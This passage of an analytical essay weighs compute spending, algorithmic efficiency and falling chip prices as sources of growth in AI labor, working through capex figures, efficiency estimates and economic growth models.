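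The history of ordinary computers supports the opposite case, which Epoch AI sets out in the same essay. The price of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computing infrastructure rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US GDP in 2000, as one would expect of a gross substitute. It then shrank relative to the economy even though computers kept getting cheaper, possibly because consumer markets became saturated. A second phone, for example, adds little because a person can only use one at a time. If AI stays close to today's chatbots, most people will eventually have as much of it as they want, and a method that halves the compute per answer will then roughly halve the compute in use.

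The elasticity depends on what AI can do. An AI system that could replace workers in most jobs would compete for the roughly 60% of US GDP that goes to labor. When Epoch AI wrote the essay, spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6% of GDP, which would leave room for a hundredfold increase.

This argument makes continued growth in spending more plausible, but it weakens the claim that spending is the original source of growth. In the bottom row of the table, AI work grows 12.3×, and the log shares are 55% for efficiency and 45% for spending. But the firm raised its spending from $10 only because better algorithms had improved efficiency.

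### The GDP ceiling

The table projects US compute spending forward from Korinek and McKelvey's 2025 figure of $219 billion. One path grows 2.42× a year, the latest growth rate of that spending, and the other grows 1.7× a year, the slower rate of the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure. The table compares both paths with a GDP of $30 trillion.

| Year | At 2.42× a year ($ billion) | Share of GDP | At 1.7× a year ($ billion) | Share of GDP |
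|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 219 | 0.7% | 219 | 0.7% |
| 2026 | 530 | 1.8% | 373 | 1.2% |
| 2027 | 1,284 | 4.3% | 633 | 2.1% |
| 2028 | 3,107 | 10.4% | 1,077 | 3.6% |
| 2029 | 7,518 | 25% | 1,831 | 6.1% |
| 2030 | 18,194 | 61% | 3,112 | 10.4% |

If spending grows 2.42× a year, it passes 10% of GDP in 2028 and equals labor's entire share of GDP in 2030. At the slower rate, it would pass 10% only two years later. If GDP grew 5% a year in dollar terms, spending at the faster rate would reach 10% early in 2029 instead of 2028.

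Ten percent of GDP is not a hard limit, because American data centers also serve foreign customers and AI that does a large part of the economy's work would raise GDP itself. But on the faster path, spending rises from 2% of GDP to 10% in two years, so customers would have to pay for this almost immediately, from other budgets or from output that AI had already added. At 2.42× a year, even the hundredfold increase in Epoch AI's optimistic case would be complete in a little over five years.

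### Capital expenditure and how companies pay for it

So far, the largest buyers are still accelerating. Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Their guidance for the whole year has risen since January:

| | January 2026 guidance ($ billion) | October 2026 guidance ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
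| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–740 |

Only part of this money buys chips. About 65% of Google's third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest went to data centers, which last much longer.

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald considers combined spending of a trillion dollars likely, and The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reports that Wall Street forecasters think the total could exceed that. A trillion dollars would be a record, but only about 1.37× the 2026 figure, and growth at 1.7× would require $1.24 trillion. But forecasts have been too low before. Wall Street's consensus for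 AI capital expenditure in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

Cash is becoming the tighter constraint. Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Cash capital expenditure grew about 70% a year, while operating cash flow, the money a business generates before investing, grew about 23%. The two trends cross around the third quarter of 2026, give or take a quarter, depending on the fit's starting date. They implied that Alphabet would run out of free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027. Fitzgerald finds that both companies, along with Amazon, already had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1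 billion partly reflected a European fine and stocks of chips for sale, so one quarter may exaggerate the problem.

If these companies could invest only what their operations bring in, their spending would grow 23% a year. With price-performance still rising 1.49× a year, the compute they buy would grow about 1.8× annually instead of 2.5×. Faster growth requires outside money, which they have begun to raise. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, while Amazon sold bonds. FactSet (2026) also describes large leasing arrangements, which add capacity without full payment up front.

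Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* uses a standard corporate finance diagram to explain why this matters. A company's cost of funds is low and flat while it invests its own cash, then rises as it turns to outside lenders and shareholders, so each further increase in spending needs a higher expected return. In July 2026, Moody's analysts warned that the spending plans could "threaten credit quality" at six companies. But all five companies that Epoch AI studied are profitable, so they can borrow for some time.

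Their existing commitments also make a sudden cut in spending unlikely. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for the year. Customers have contracted for much of the capacity. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Google Cloud's backlog of contracted work had nearly doubled in a quarter, to $462 billion.

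### Buildings and chip supply

Spending takes time to increase the supply of compute. Epoch AI finds that companies need about 2.1 years to build a data center that draws a gigawatt, so a site that opens at the end of 2028 has to be under construction now. Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so part of its slowdown was not caused by a lack of funds.

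Growth in the size of the largest sites may also be slowing. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current leader, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At the same pace, the record would reach about 6 million by January 2028, but Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by then. A larger site could still appear, and companies can spread their chips over more sites.

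Growth in newly sold compute slowed from about 6× a year in 2023 to 2.5× a year since. Slower growth in spending explains most of this, because price-performance barely changed in 2023. A return to the earlier rate looks unlikely. Epoch AI notes that AI capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a large acceleration in compute production would require dramatic changes in the economy.

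### Whether demand would support more spending

Companies can keep raising their budgets only if customers buy the extra compute. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the most detailed evidence that they would. It estimates how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce, then compares the growth of that supply with growth in demand.

To estimate supply, Epoch AI imagined running one model, the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.6, on all 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute. A chip first processes the user's input, which mostly takes arithmetic, then writes the answer one token at a time, which mostly takes moving data out of memory. Operators can overlap the two, so a batch of requests takes about as long as the slower of the total arithmetic and the total data movement. For a rack of 72 GB200 chips serving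 many users at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user, and the data movement takes about 869 milliseconds plus 0.5 milliseconds per user. The two times are equal at 869 users, and adding more users doesn't raise the rack's output.

Epoch AI then corrected this idealized calculation using 111 real test runs of a related model, Kimi K2.5. On average, the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. The correction reduced the estimate for a rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Across all the chips, the corrected estimate was 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. AI agents working on large software projects typically have long inputs, so they use up capacity very quickly.

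For a fixed model and request length, this capacity grows about 3.4× a year. Total memory speed grows faster, at 4.1×, but arithmetic speed is the limit in the long run. The rate may be somewhat higher for agents, since growth in inference capacity was 4.6× in the later index.

Demand is harder to observe. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the research firm Exponential View estimated about 5 billion for all providers. Both totals had grown about 10× in a year. Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers would use if everyone who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's employees averaged around a million output tokens a day, and Apple reportedly allowed some engineers $300 a day, enough to buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At those rates, roughly 14 million engineers would use between 200 million and 4 billion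 output tokens a second.

Whether that is a shortage depends mostly on how long the requests are. If eight ninths of the 5 billion tokens were input, as in the short requests, providers generated about 560 million output tokens a second, and the chips could have generated 36 times as many. With demand growing 10× a year and supply 3.4×, demand would catch up with supply in about three years. For the longest requests, the top of the range for software engineers is already eight times what the chips could supply.

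The 10× figure is also a weak measure of unmet demand, because it counts tokens that companies did serve. Hardware capacity grew only about a third as fast, so providers must have served more tokens per unit of capacity, for example by using smaller or more efficient models or by putting idle chips to work. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know the mix of models behind the totals, and that prices changed over the period. If the growth came from cheap tokens served by small models, spending could have risen much less than tenfold.

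Still, several signs in 2026 pointed to a real shortage. Anthropic reduced its users' quotas at peak hours, and the rent on H100s rose almost 40% in under six months. A shortage encourages companies to invest, which supports the view that spending can keep growing for a few more years. But while new data centers are being built, customers bidding for the same chips mostly raise the price, so measured spending grows faster than the supply of AI labor.

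## The case that algorithmic efficiency is the main source

Algorithmic efficiency accounted for the largest share of growth in Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2025, but that share is a residual. More direct evidence comes from estimates of how much less compute it takes each year to train a model of a given ability, and from what Anthropic has disclosed about its own models. This evidence mostly indicates that algorithms contribute more than spending to growth in training. The efficiency gains in inference are also large, but probably smaller than falling prices suggest.

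### What the improvements are

On its *AI software progress* page, Epoch AI counts better algorithms, data and training techniques as software progress. The software that runs finished models has improved too. Some of these improvements make a model cheaper to create, some cheaper to run, and several do both.

| Improvement | How it saves compute | Training efficiency | Inference efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
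| Better data | The model learns more from each word it reads | Rises | Rises only if the developer then shrinks the model |
| Better training methods | Each training step improves the model more | Rises | Rises only if the developer then shrinks the model |
| FlashAttention | The chip moves less data in and out of memory | Rises | Rises |
| Multi-query attention | The model stores less about the text it has already read | Little change | Rises |
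| Mixture of experts | Each token passes through only part of the model | Rises | Rises |
| Distillation | A small model learns from a larger one's output | Rises if one ignores the cost of the larger model | Rises |
| Serving software | Chips handle many requests together and store numbers in fewer bits | No change | Rises |

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, into blocks and uses only a few blocks for each token. A model that has 400 billion weights but uses only 40 billion for each token needs about a tenth as many operations per token as one that uses all 400 billion. The chips still have to hold every weight in memory, so the cost per token usually falls by a smaller percentage than the number of operations.

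Developers build up gains in algorithmic efficiency over several generations of models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogs the innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and traces some of them to three earlier models.

Better data may account for more of algorithmic progress than the name suggests. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that a model of GPT-4's size would do substantially worse on every benchmark if it were trained on the kind of data used for GPT-3. Nobody seems to have run that experiment, so it is hard to say how much of the progress comes from data. The essay also suggests that developers choose data that resembles the tests. If so, benchmark scores overstate how much more useful work a model can do.

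Other software work doesn't show up in efficiency estimates. Keeping chips busy gets harder as they become faster and as developers spread training over more of them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical company that gets the same percentage of its chips' rated speed as it did last year, but on a larger training run. Its engineers may have worked hard to achieve that, but an outsider would see only growth in compute.

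### How researchers estimate training efficiency

Plotting a model's performance against the compute used to train it gives a rising curve. Better methods shift this curve to the left, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, because the same performance then takes less compute. If a score that took 10^25 operations last year takes 2 × 10^24 this year, training efficiency has risen 5×.

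Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so simply comparing a 2022 model with a 2025 model can't show which one made the difference. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted performance to both compute and date, and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year. Korinek and McKelvey use this figure, but its data stop in 2023 and mainly cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

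Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the evidence to 2025. Any single benchmark is useful for only a year or two before the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so they placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its own capability. Since many models took several of the same benchmarks, the 1,324 scores link up, and one can compare models that never took the same test. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65.

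They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k · ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in the same family share a training recipe and differ mostly in compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. The average k was 0.168, so doubling the compute adds about 0.12 units of capability.

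Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To offset that rise and keep capability constant, the log of training compute, ln(F), would have to fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, a year. The training compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

That estimate is very uncertain, because each family gives a different k:

| Family used to find k | k | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
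|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

If k is smaller, compute accounts for less of the rise in capability and algorithms account for more. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also tried tracking the models with the best methods (the highest b) instead of those with the highest capability, and got an estimate of about 9× a year.

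With an algorithmic gain of 6×, algorithms would replace spending as the largest factor in frontier training. They would account for 53% of the growth in effective compute, spending for 37% and hardware for 10%. With a gain of 3×, spending led algorithms by 46% to 41%. Even the 4× estimate from LLaMA 2 puts algorithms slightly ahead, at 46% to 42%. The bottom of that estimate's interval, 1×, would mean no algorithmic progress, which is very hard to believe given everything else known about these models.

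*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gives a much higher estimate. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute to date, and finds that the compute needed fell by 16× to 60× a year between 2023 and 2025. Catching up is probably easier than leading, since a follower can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's output. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for a similar reason, because a small model's own training compute doesn't include the compute used for its teacher. For the supply of AI labor, though, catching up is arguably what matters, because a cheap model that can do last year's work adds to that supply even if it doesn't advance the frontier.

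All these estimates share a weakness that matters for AI labor. After October 2024, every model that set a new record in the Rosetta Stone data was a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering. Reasoning raises capability for a given amount of training compute, so it counts as a gain in training efficiency. But a longer answer takes more compute to produce, and part of the saving in training has therefore become a cost in inference. (The method also assumes an equal gain at every size of training run, although some methods help large runs more, as Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses.)

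### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Unlike outsiders, he does not have to guess how much compute went into most frontier models. The main evidence is that most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that this total includes training after pretraining.

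The Rosetta Stone scale allows a rough estimate of how much training compute contributed. A model trained with 10^26 operations used 4.8 times as much compute as GPT-4, which would add about 0.26 units of capability with k at 0.168. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4. If a Claude model from 2026 trained with that much compute had only matched GPT-5, the extra training compute would explain a quarter of its lead over GPT-4. Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were presumably better than GPT-5, so training compute's share would be smaller still. Better methods and data would have to explain the rest, apart from the part that comes from spending more compute on each answer.

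Kaplan's other comparisons show that some of the gains came from something other than better pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The comparison between companies is loose, since they measure loss on different text, and Anthropic did not evaluate all the models in the same way.

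These differences come largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so better algorithms don't account for all of the ten-point gap between the Sonnet models. Still, the gap shows that the 3× estimate misses much recent progress because it is based on pretraining.

Anthropic's large compute budget is consistent with small training runs, because each run would use little of it. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's compute spending has grown about 90-fold since 2023, to close to $40 billion a year. At the roughly 10^18 operations per dollar that xAI got for Grok 4, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million. Ten such runs a year would take less than 3% of Anthropic's current spending.

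Most of the money must therefore go to other things, mainly serving customers and running experiments. The $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research and training compute in 2025 would have paid for about 40 such runs. This fits Kaplan's other remark, that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Algorithmic progress can account for most of the growth in capabilities even when researchers use enormous amounts of compute to find it. A log share then understates the contribution of spending.

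### The 25× calculation

The figures so far concern the creation of models. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts growth in the number of AI workers at 25× a year, which combines a 10× gain in inference efficiency with 2.5× growth in inference compute. On a log scale, efficiency accounts for 72% of the total.

They derive the 2.5× in two ways. First, the total computing capacity of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3× a year since 2019, and an even split between training and inference would make inference compute grow at the same rate. Second, the revenue of major AI companies was growing 2× to 3× a year, while new chips gave about 1.35× more computing per dollar. The lower revenue figure gives 2 × 1.35, or 2.7×.

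The 10× efficiency gain comes from token prices, which also reflect better chips, so better chips are counted twice. Dividing the 10× by the 1.35× improvement in chips corrects for this and lowers the efficiency gain to 7.4× and the growth in AI workers to 18.5×.

A rounding error works in the other direction. The token price in the comparison fell 500-fold between late November 2022 and March 2025, or about 2.3 years, which is 15× a year, not 10×. Dividing 15× by the gain from chips would still leave 11×. The published 25× may therefore be about right as a reading of prices, though partly by luck.

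A larger problem is that the price may not measure efficiency at all. The comparison uses only two models. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, had 175 billion weights and scored 64.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights and scored 73.0. Neither is a mixture of experts, so operations per token are roughly proportional to weights, and the newer model needs about 1/22 as many operations. Over 2.3 years, that is a gain of 3.8× a year.

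On a log scale, the smaller model accounts for half of the 500-fold price drop, so chips, serving software and margins must account for the other half. Better serving software is a true efficiency gain, but lower margins could be a large part of that second half, because OpenAI had few competitors in 2022, whereas any cloud company can sell access to Llama. How much the price of a fixed amount of work has fallen also depends on the test used to measure it.

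### Turning cheaper training into more workers

MacAskill and Moorhouse's second argument for the 10× relies on the growth of effective training compute (4.5× a year from physical compute and 3× from algorithms) and on their rule that each doubling of it halves the cost of running a model. Cheaper training adds AI workers mainly when developers use it to build smaller models, so the argument depends heavily on how much gains in training efficiency also make models more efficient to run.

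Suppose a model with 100 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion tokens, does a certain job. Training compute is proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. If training efficiency rises 4×, the developer can train a model to do the same job with about half as many weights and tokens. Running the model then takes half as many operations per token, so the same chips can run twice as many workers.

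In this example, a 4× gain in training efficiency produced only a 2× gain in inference efficiency. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the same ratio in a note, based on research into the best balance between model size and data. Their main text instead assumes a ratio close to one to one. That resembles a result from a simple board game, in which 10× more training compute replaced about 15× as much compute during play. For language models, the note implies that inference efficiency grows with the square root of effective training compute, so a 10× gain in effective compute would raise inference efficiency by 3.2×, close to the 3.8× implied by the two models' sizes.

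The square root is probably too low as a general rule. The developer in the example also saved three quarters of the training compute, and could use that compute to train an even smaller model for longer. Distillation and serving software add gains that training estimates don't capture. But counting only the part of the 10× that comes from algorithms lowers the figure again.

The next table combines several estimates of algorithmic efficiency with the 2.5× growth in inference compute, which is the product of 1.35× from chips and 1.85× from spending.

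| Basis for the efficiency gain | Yearly gain | Growth in AI workers | Log share of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token prices, as published | 10× | 25× | 72% |
| Token prices, without better chips | 7.4× | 18.5× | 69% |
| Sizes of the two models | 3.8× | 9.5× | 59% |
| Square root of a 6× gain in training | 2.4× | 6.1× | 49% |
| Square root of a 3× gain in training | 1.7× | 4.3× | 38% |

Efficiency is the largest of the three factors in every row but the last, where spending leads with 42%. That row uses the oldest estimate of training efficiency and the least favorable exchange rate, and it omits serving software, so it is better read as a lower bound on efficiency's share. The case for algorithms is fairly strong, but 25× a year seems closer to the top of the range than to the middle.

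Developers can also use the same improvement to make models more capable instead of cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people mostly use models near the frontier, which suggests that developers use much of the gain this way. They therefore treat their 25× as an underestimate of growth in research effort, since a smarter researcher is often worth more than two ordinary ones. Using the gain for capability also makes the 25× less suitable as a forecast of how many copies will actually run.

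### Growth without larger training runs

If algorithms contribute this much, AI labor should keep growing after companies stop enlarging their training runs. MacAskill and Moorhouse test this with a conservative scenario for the ten years after AI systems match the combined research effort of all human researchers. The scenario assumes that electricity limits have already stopped the growth of training runs and that AI systems don't set off a self-reinforcing acceleration in software.

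| | Yearly growth | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | None | None |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5× | 10,000× |
| Inference compute | 2× | 1,000× |
| AI research effort | 5× | 10 million× |

They estimate that a 10,000-fold increase in research effort would be enough to fit a century of technological progress into a decade, even after allowing for slow physical experiments. The increase in the scenario is a thousand times larger than that. The scenario also doesn't need implausibly good algorithms. They very roughly estimate that language models take 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, so a 10,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency would still leave the models less efficient than a human brain.

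Although training compute doesn't grow in this scenario, inference compute still doubles every year for a decade. That thousandfold increase requires either much more spending or far cheaper chips. If inference compute stayed flat as well, research effort would grow 10,000×, exactly the amount required. But that figure assumes a one-for-one exchange between training and inference efficiency. If the exchange follows a square root instead, efficiency would multiply the number of AI researchers by only 100. Their number would then grow 100,000× if inference compute still doubled every year, which is enough, but only 100× if it stayed flat, which is far too little. Smarter models could make up some of the difference.

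The assumption about algorithms is also more optimistic than the one MacAskill and Moorhouse make elsewhere in the paper. For the period when training runs are still growing, they assume that each tenfold increase in training compute brings a 5.4-fold gain in training efficiency. By that ratio, algorithms would stop improving when training runs stopped growing. In the conservative scenario, algorithms keep improving at 2.5× a year, only slightly slower than the paper's current figure of 3×. One possible justification is that AI researchers would by then supply as many ideas as all human researchers do, and their numbers would still be rising, though they would also need enough compute to test those ideas.

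## The case that falling chip prices set the long-run pace

In most estimates so far, better hardware has contributed less to the growth of AI labor than spending or algorithms. But spending on compute can outgrow the economy only for a limited time, and algorithms may eventually get close to the fewest operations a task needs. AI labor would then grow mainly because chips kept getting cheaper.

Suppose spending grows only as fast as an economy growing 5% a year, while chip performance per dollar keeps improving at its recent rate of 49% a year. Compute then grows 1.56× a year, and chips account for 89% of that growth on a log scale. But if algorithmic efficiency also keeps tripling every year, chips account for only 26% of the growth in AI labor. Falling chip prices therefore set the long-run pace only if algorithmic progress slows well before chip progress does.

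### A growth model with machine workers

In 2001, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, added computers that can do human jobs to a standard growth model. Output in the model is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where A is general technology, L is labor, K is ordinary capital, and M is the ordinary computers that help people work. Labor includes both people and machines intelligent enough to replace them. At first such machines cost more than they could earn, so nobody builds any. Once computers are cheap enough, investors buy machine workers and collect their wages.

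Hanson assumes that computer prices fall at a steady rate, however much or little people spend on computers. New capital is available instantly and never wears out, and investors always demand the same interest rate. The exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output. These diminishing returns keep growth steady. The growth rate is

g = (a + α·n + γ·h) / (1 − β − γ)

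where a is the growth rate of general technology, n is the growth rate of the human population, and h is the rate at which computer prices fall. When machines take over, labor's exponent moves from the human term to the computer term, because the size of the workforce then depends on the price of computers instead of on births.

| | Before machine workers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent on human labor | 0.25 | 0 |
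| Exponent on computers, including machine workers | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Exponent on other capital | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Growth of output | 4.3% a year | 45% a year |
| Doubling time of output | 16 years | 18 months |

These figures are based on general technology improving 1% a year, the population growing 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years, a continuous rate of about 35% a year. After the transition, the numerator is 1% plus 0.27 × 35%, or a little over 10%. Dividing it by 0.23 gives 45%. The division accounts for reinvestment, since extra output pays for more machines and capital, which produce more output.

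In continuous terms, output grows 45% a year and computer prices fall 35% a year, so the number of machine workers grows 80% a year, which multiplies it by 2.2 each year. The accounting used for 2025 would attribute 57% of that growth, in log terms, to spending and 43% to hardware. But spending grows in this model only because the economy does, and the economy grows mostly because computers get cheaper, so nearly all the growth depends on hardware. If computer prices stopped falling, output and the number of machine workers would both grow only 4.3% a year (1% / 0.23).

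Two variations in the paper change the result substantially. If people keep some jobs, perhaps because customers value human service, and the exponent on human labor falls only to 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. In the other variation, technology improves with experience, so computer prices fall faster when people build more computers. Shifting one percentage point of output from human labor to machines then removes the steady state, and growth keeps accelerating. This second variation is arguably closer to how chip making works, but it makes falling chip prices partly a result of spending.

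### Growth from workers that money can buy

The model in Erdil and Besiroglu's paper drops the diminishing returns. Output is

Y = A · L^α · K^(1−α)

and the exponents add up to one, so twice as many workers with twice as much capital produce twice as much. People save a share s of output and spend a fraction f of their savings on AI workers, at c dollars each. The rest goes to ordinary capital. Ignoring wear, the workforce grows by sfY/c a year and capital grows by s(1 − f)Y.

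In steady growth, the two stocks grow at the same rate, so their ratio must equal the ratio in which people buy them:

L/K = f / ((1 − f)·c)

Capital's growth rate is s(1 − f)Y/K, and Y/K equals A·(L/K)^α. Substituting the ratio gives

g = s · A · f^α · (1 − f)^(1−α) · c^(−α)

Growth is fastest when f equals α, which Erdil and Besiroglu set at 0.7. They calculate A from the US economy in 2019, when about 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion of output. If an AI worker costs $15,000 and the saving rate is 20%, growth is 30% a year, the paper's threshold for "explosive" growth.

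| Cost of one AI worker | Growth of output at a 20% saving rate |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% |
| $30,000 | 19% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $7,500 | 49% |
| $1,500 | 152% |

Halving the cost multiplies growth by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. The first row uses a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^16 operations a second instead of 10^15, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at that price. The $15,000 is close to the cost of the chips alone. In a footnote, they assume that three years of energy costs as much as the chip. Including energy raises the cost of a worker to about $36,000 and lowers growth to about 16%.

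Depreciation matters even more, because the formula gives growth before subtracting it. If both stocks lose 30% a year, the rate that *GATE* assumes for compute, growth at $15,000 per worker falls from 30% to roughly zero, and people would have to save 40% of output to restore it. That rate is too high for ordinary capital, since buildings last much longer than chips. But depreciation can make halving c raise growth by more than the factor of 1.6. At 30% depreciation, growth would rise from roughly zero to 19%.

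If c keeps falling, the model has no steady state. Capital grows at a constant rate only if the ratio of workers to capital is constant. But if that ratio were constant, each dollar would buy more and more workers, and the workforce would grow faster every year. The ratio must therefore rise, and growth rises with it. In the 2001 model, the same steady fall in prices produces steady growth because of diminishing returns. Hanson chose diminishing returns to be conservative and notes that growth theory often favors constant or increasing returns. A fixed supply of land or energy would be a reason to assume diminishing returns.

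Without any progress in chips, the boom ends in the 2001 model, but in Erdil and Besiroglu's model a constant price of $15,000 is enough for 30% growth indefinitely, because reinvestment alone multiplies the workers. Spending can keep growing at that rate without outgrowing the economy, because the economy grows just as fast. So whether hardware governs the long run depends partly on the returns to scale, which nobody has observed in an economy of machine workers.

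The second model doesn't single out chips either. The cost of an AI worker, c, is the number of operations the worker needs divided by the number of operations a dollar buys. A method that halves the operations needed lowers c as much as a chip that doubles the operations per dollar. If algorithms improve faster than chips, they account for most of the fall in c.

Some costs would respond to neither. Erdil and Besiroglu leave out robot bodies, and they put the cost of an industrial spot-welding robot at around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one at that price, c would be $115,000 and growth about 7%. Halving the price of compute would then raise growth by only about a twentieth. Aghion and Jones make the general point that growth may depend less on what we are good at than on what is essential and hard to improve. Work done entirely on a computer needs no robot, so cheaper chips should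 do more for that kind of labor than for the whole economy.

### How steadily computing has become cheaper

Both models take the price of computing as given, so the argument depends on how reliably that price falls. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, matched the prices of ordinary processors (CPUs) to their scores on standard benchmarks. They also used Epoch AI's earlier data on graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip from which most AI chips descend. They report declines in cost as changes in base-10 logarithms, which the table converts to yearly growth factors. The last column shows the growth after the transition that Hanson's formula gives for each rate.

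| Hardware | Period | Growth in price-performance | Implied growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 2000–2005 | 1.57× | 57% |
| CPUs | 2005–2015 | 1.23× | 29% |
| CPUs | 2015–2022 | 1.03× | 8% |
| GPUs | 2006–2015 | 1.39× | 43% |
| GPUs | 2015–2022 | 1.21× | 26% |
| AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.49× | 51% |

Price-performance has always risen, but at a rate too variable to treat as constant. The improvement slowed first for CPUs. Until about 2004, engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip without increasing its power use, a pattern called Dennard scaling. When that ended, heat stopped them from raising clock speeds, so they added more cores instead. Programs that can be split into many parallel parts kept getting cheaper to run, while those that must run one step at a time gained much less.

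AI calculations split easily into parts that can run in parallel, which helps explain why GPUs kept improving after CPUs had almost stalled. The slowdown in GPUs after 2015 is also statistically significant, though its size is uncertain. The 95% interval for growth since then is 1.12× to 1.30× a year.

Performance per dollar grew faster for AI chips than for GPUs in general. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300, released in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016. According to Epoch AI, it delivers about 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys 37 times as much. That is growth of 1.49× a year over nine years, the same as the trend for 2023 to 2025, so the recent rate is not just the effect of one good generation of chips.

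The GPU series includes many chips that nobody designed for AI and measures all of them in 32-bit arithmetic. Much of the difference probably comes from specialization, such as circuits built for the matrix calculations in neural networks. Specialization has limits. A company can move its work from general processors to AI chips only once, and later gains have to come from better AI chips. Shorter numbers have also raised the count of operations per second. Chips have gone from 32-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, and only two more halvings remain before they reach a single bit. (Epoch AI's measure of performance corrects for this.)

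Hanson noted in 2001 that the price trend would produce cheap computers as powerful as a human brain by roughly 2025, so people who saw hardware as the limit often predicted machine intelligence for that year. By Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of the brain's computing power, the hardware arrived roughly on time. Yet the world economy is nowhere near doubling every 18 months, because cheap computation doesn't add labor on tasks that AI can't yet do.

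### How much room physics leaves

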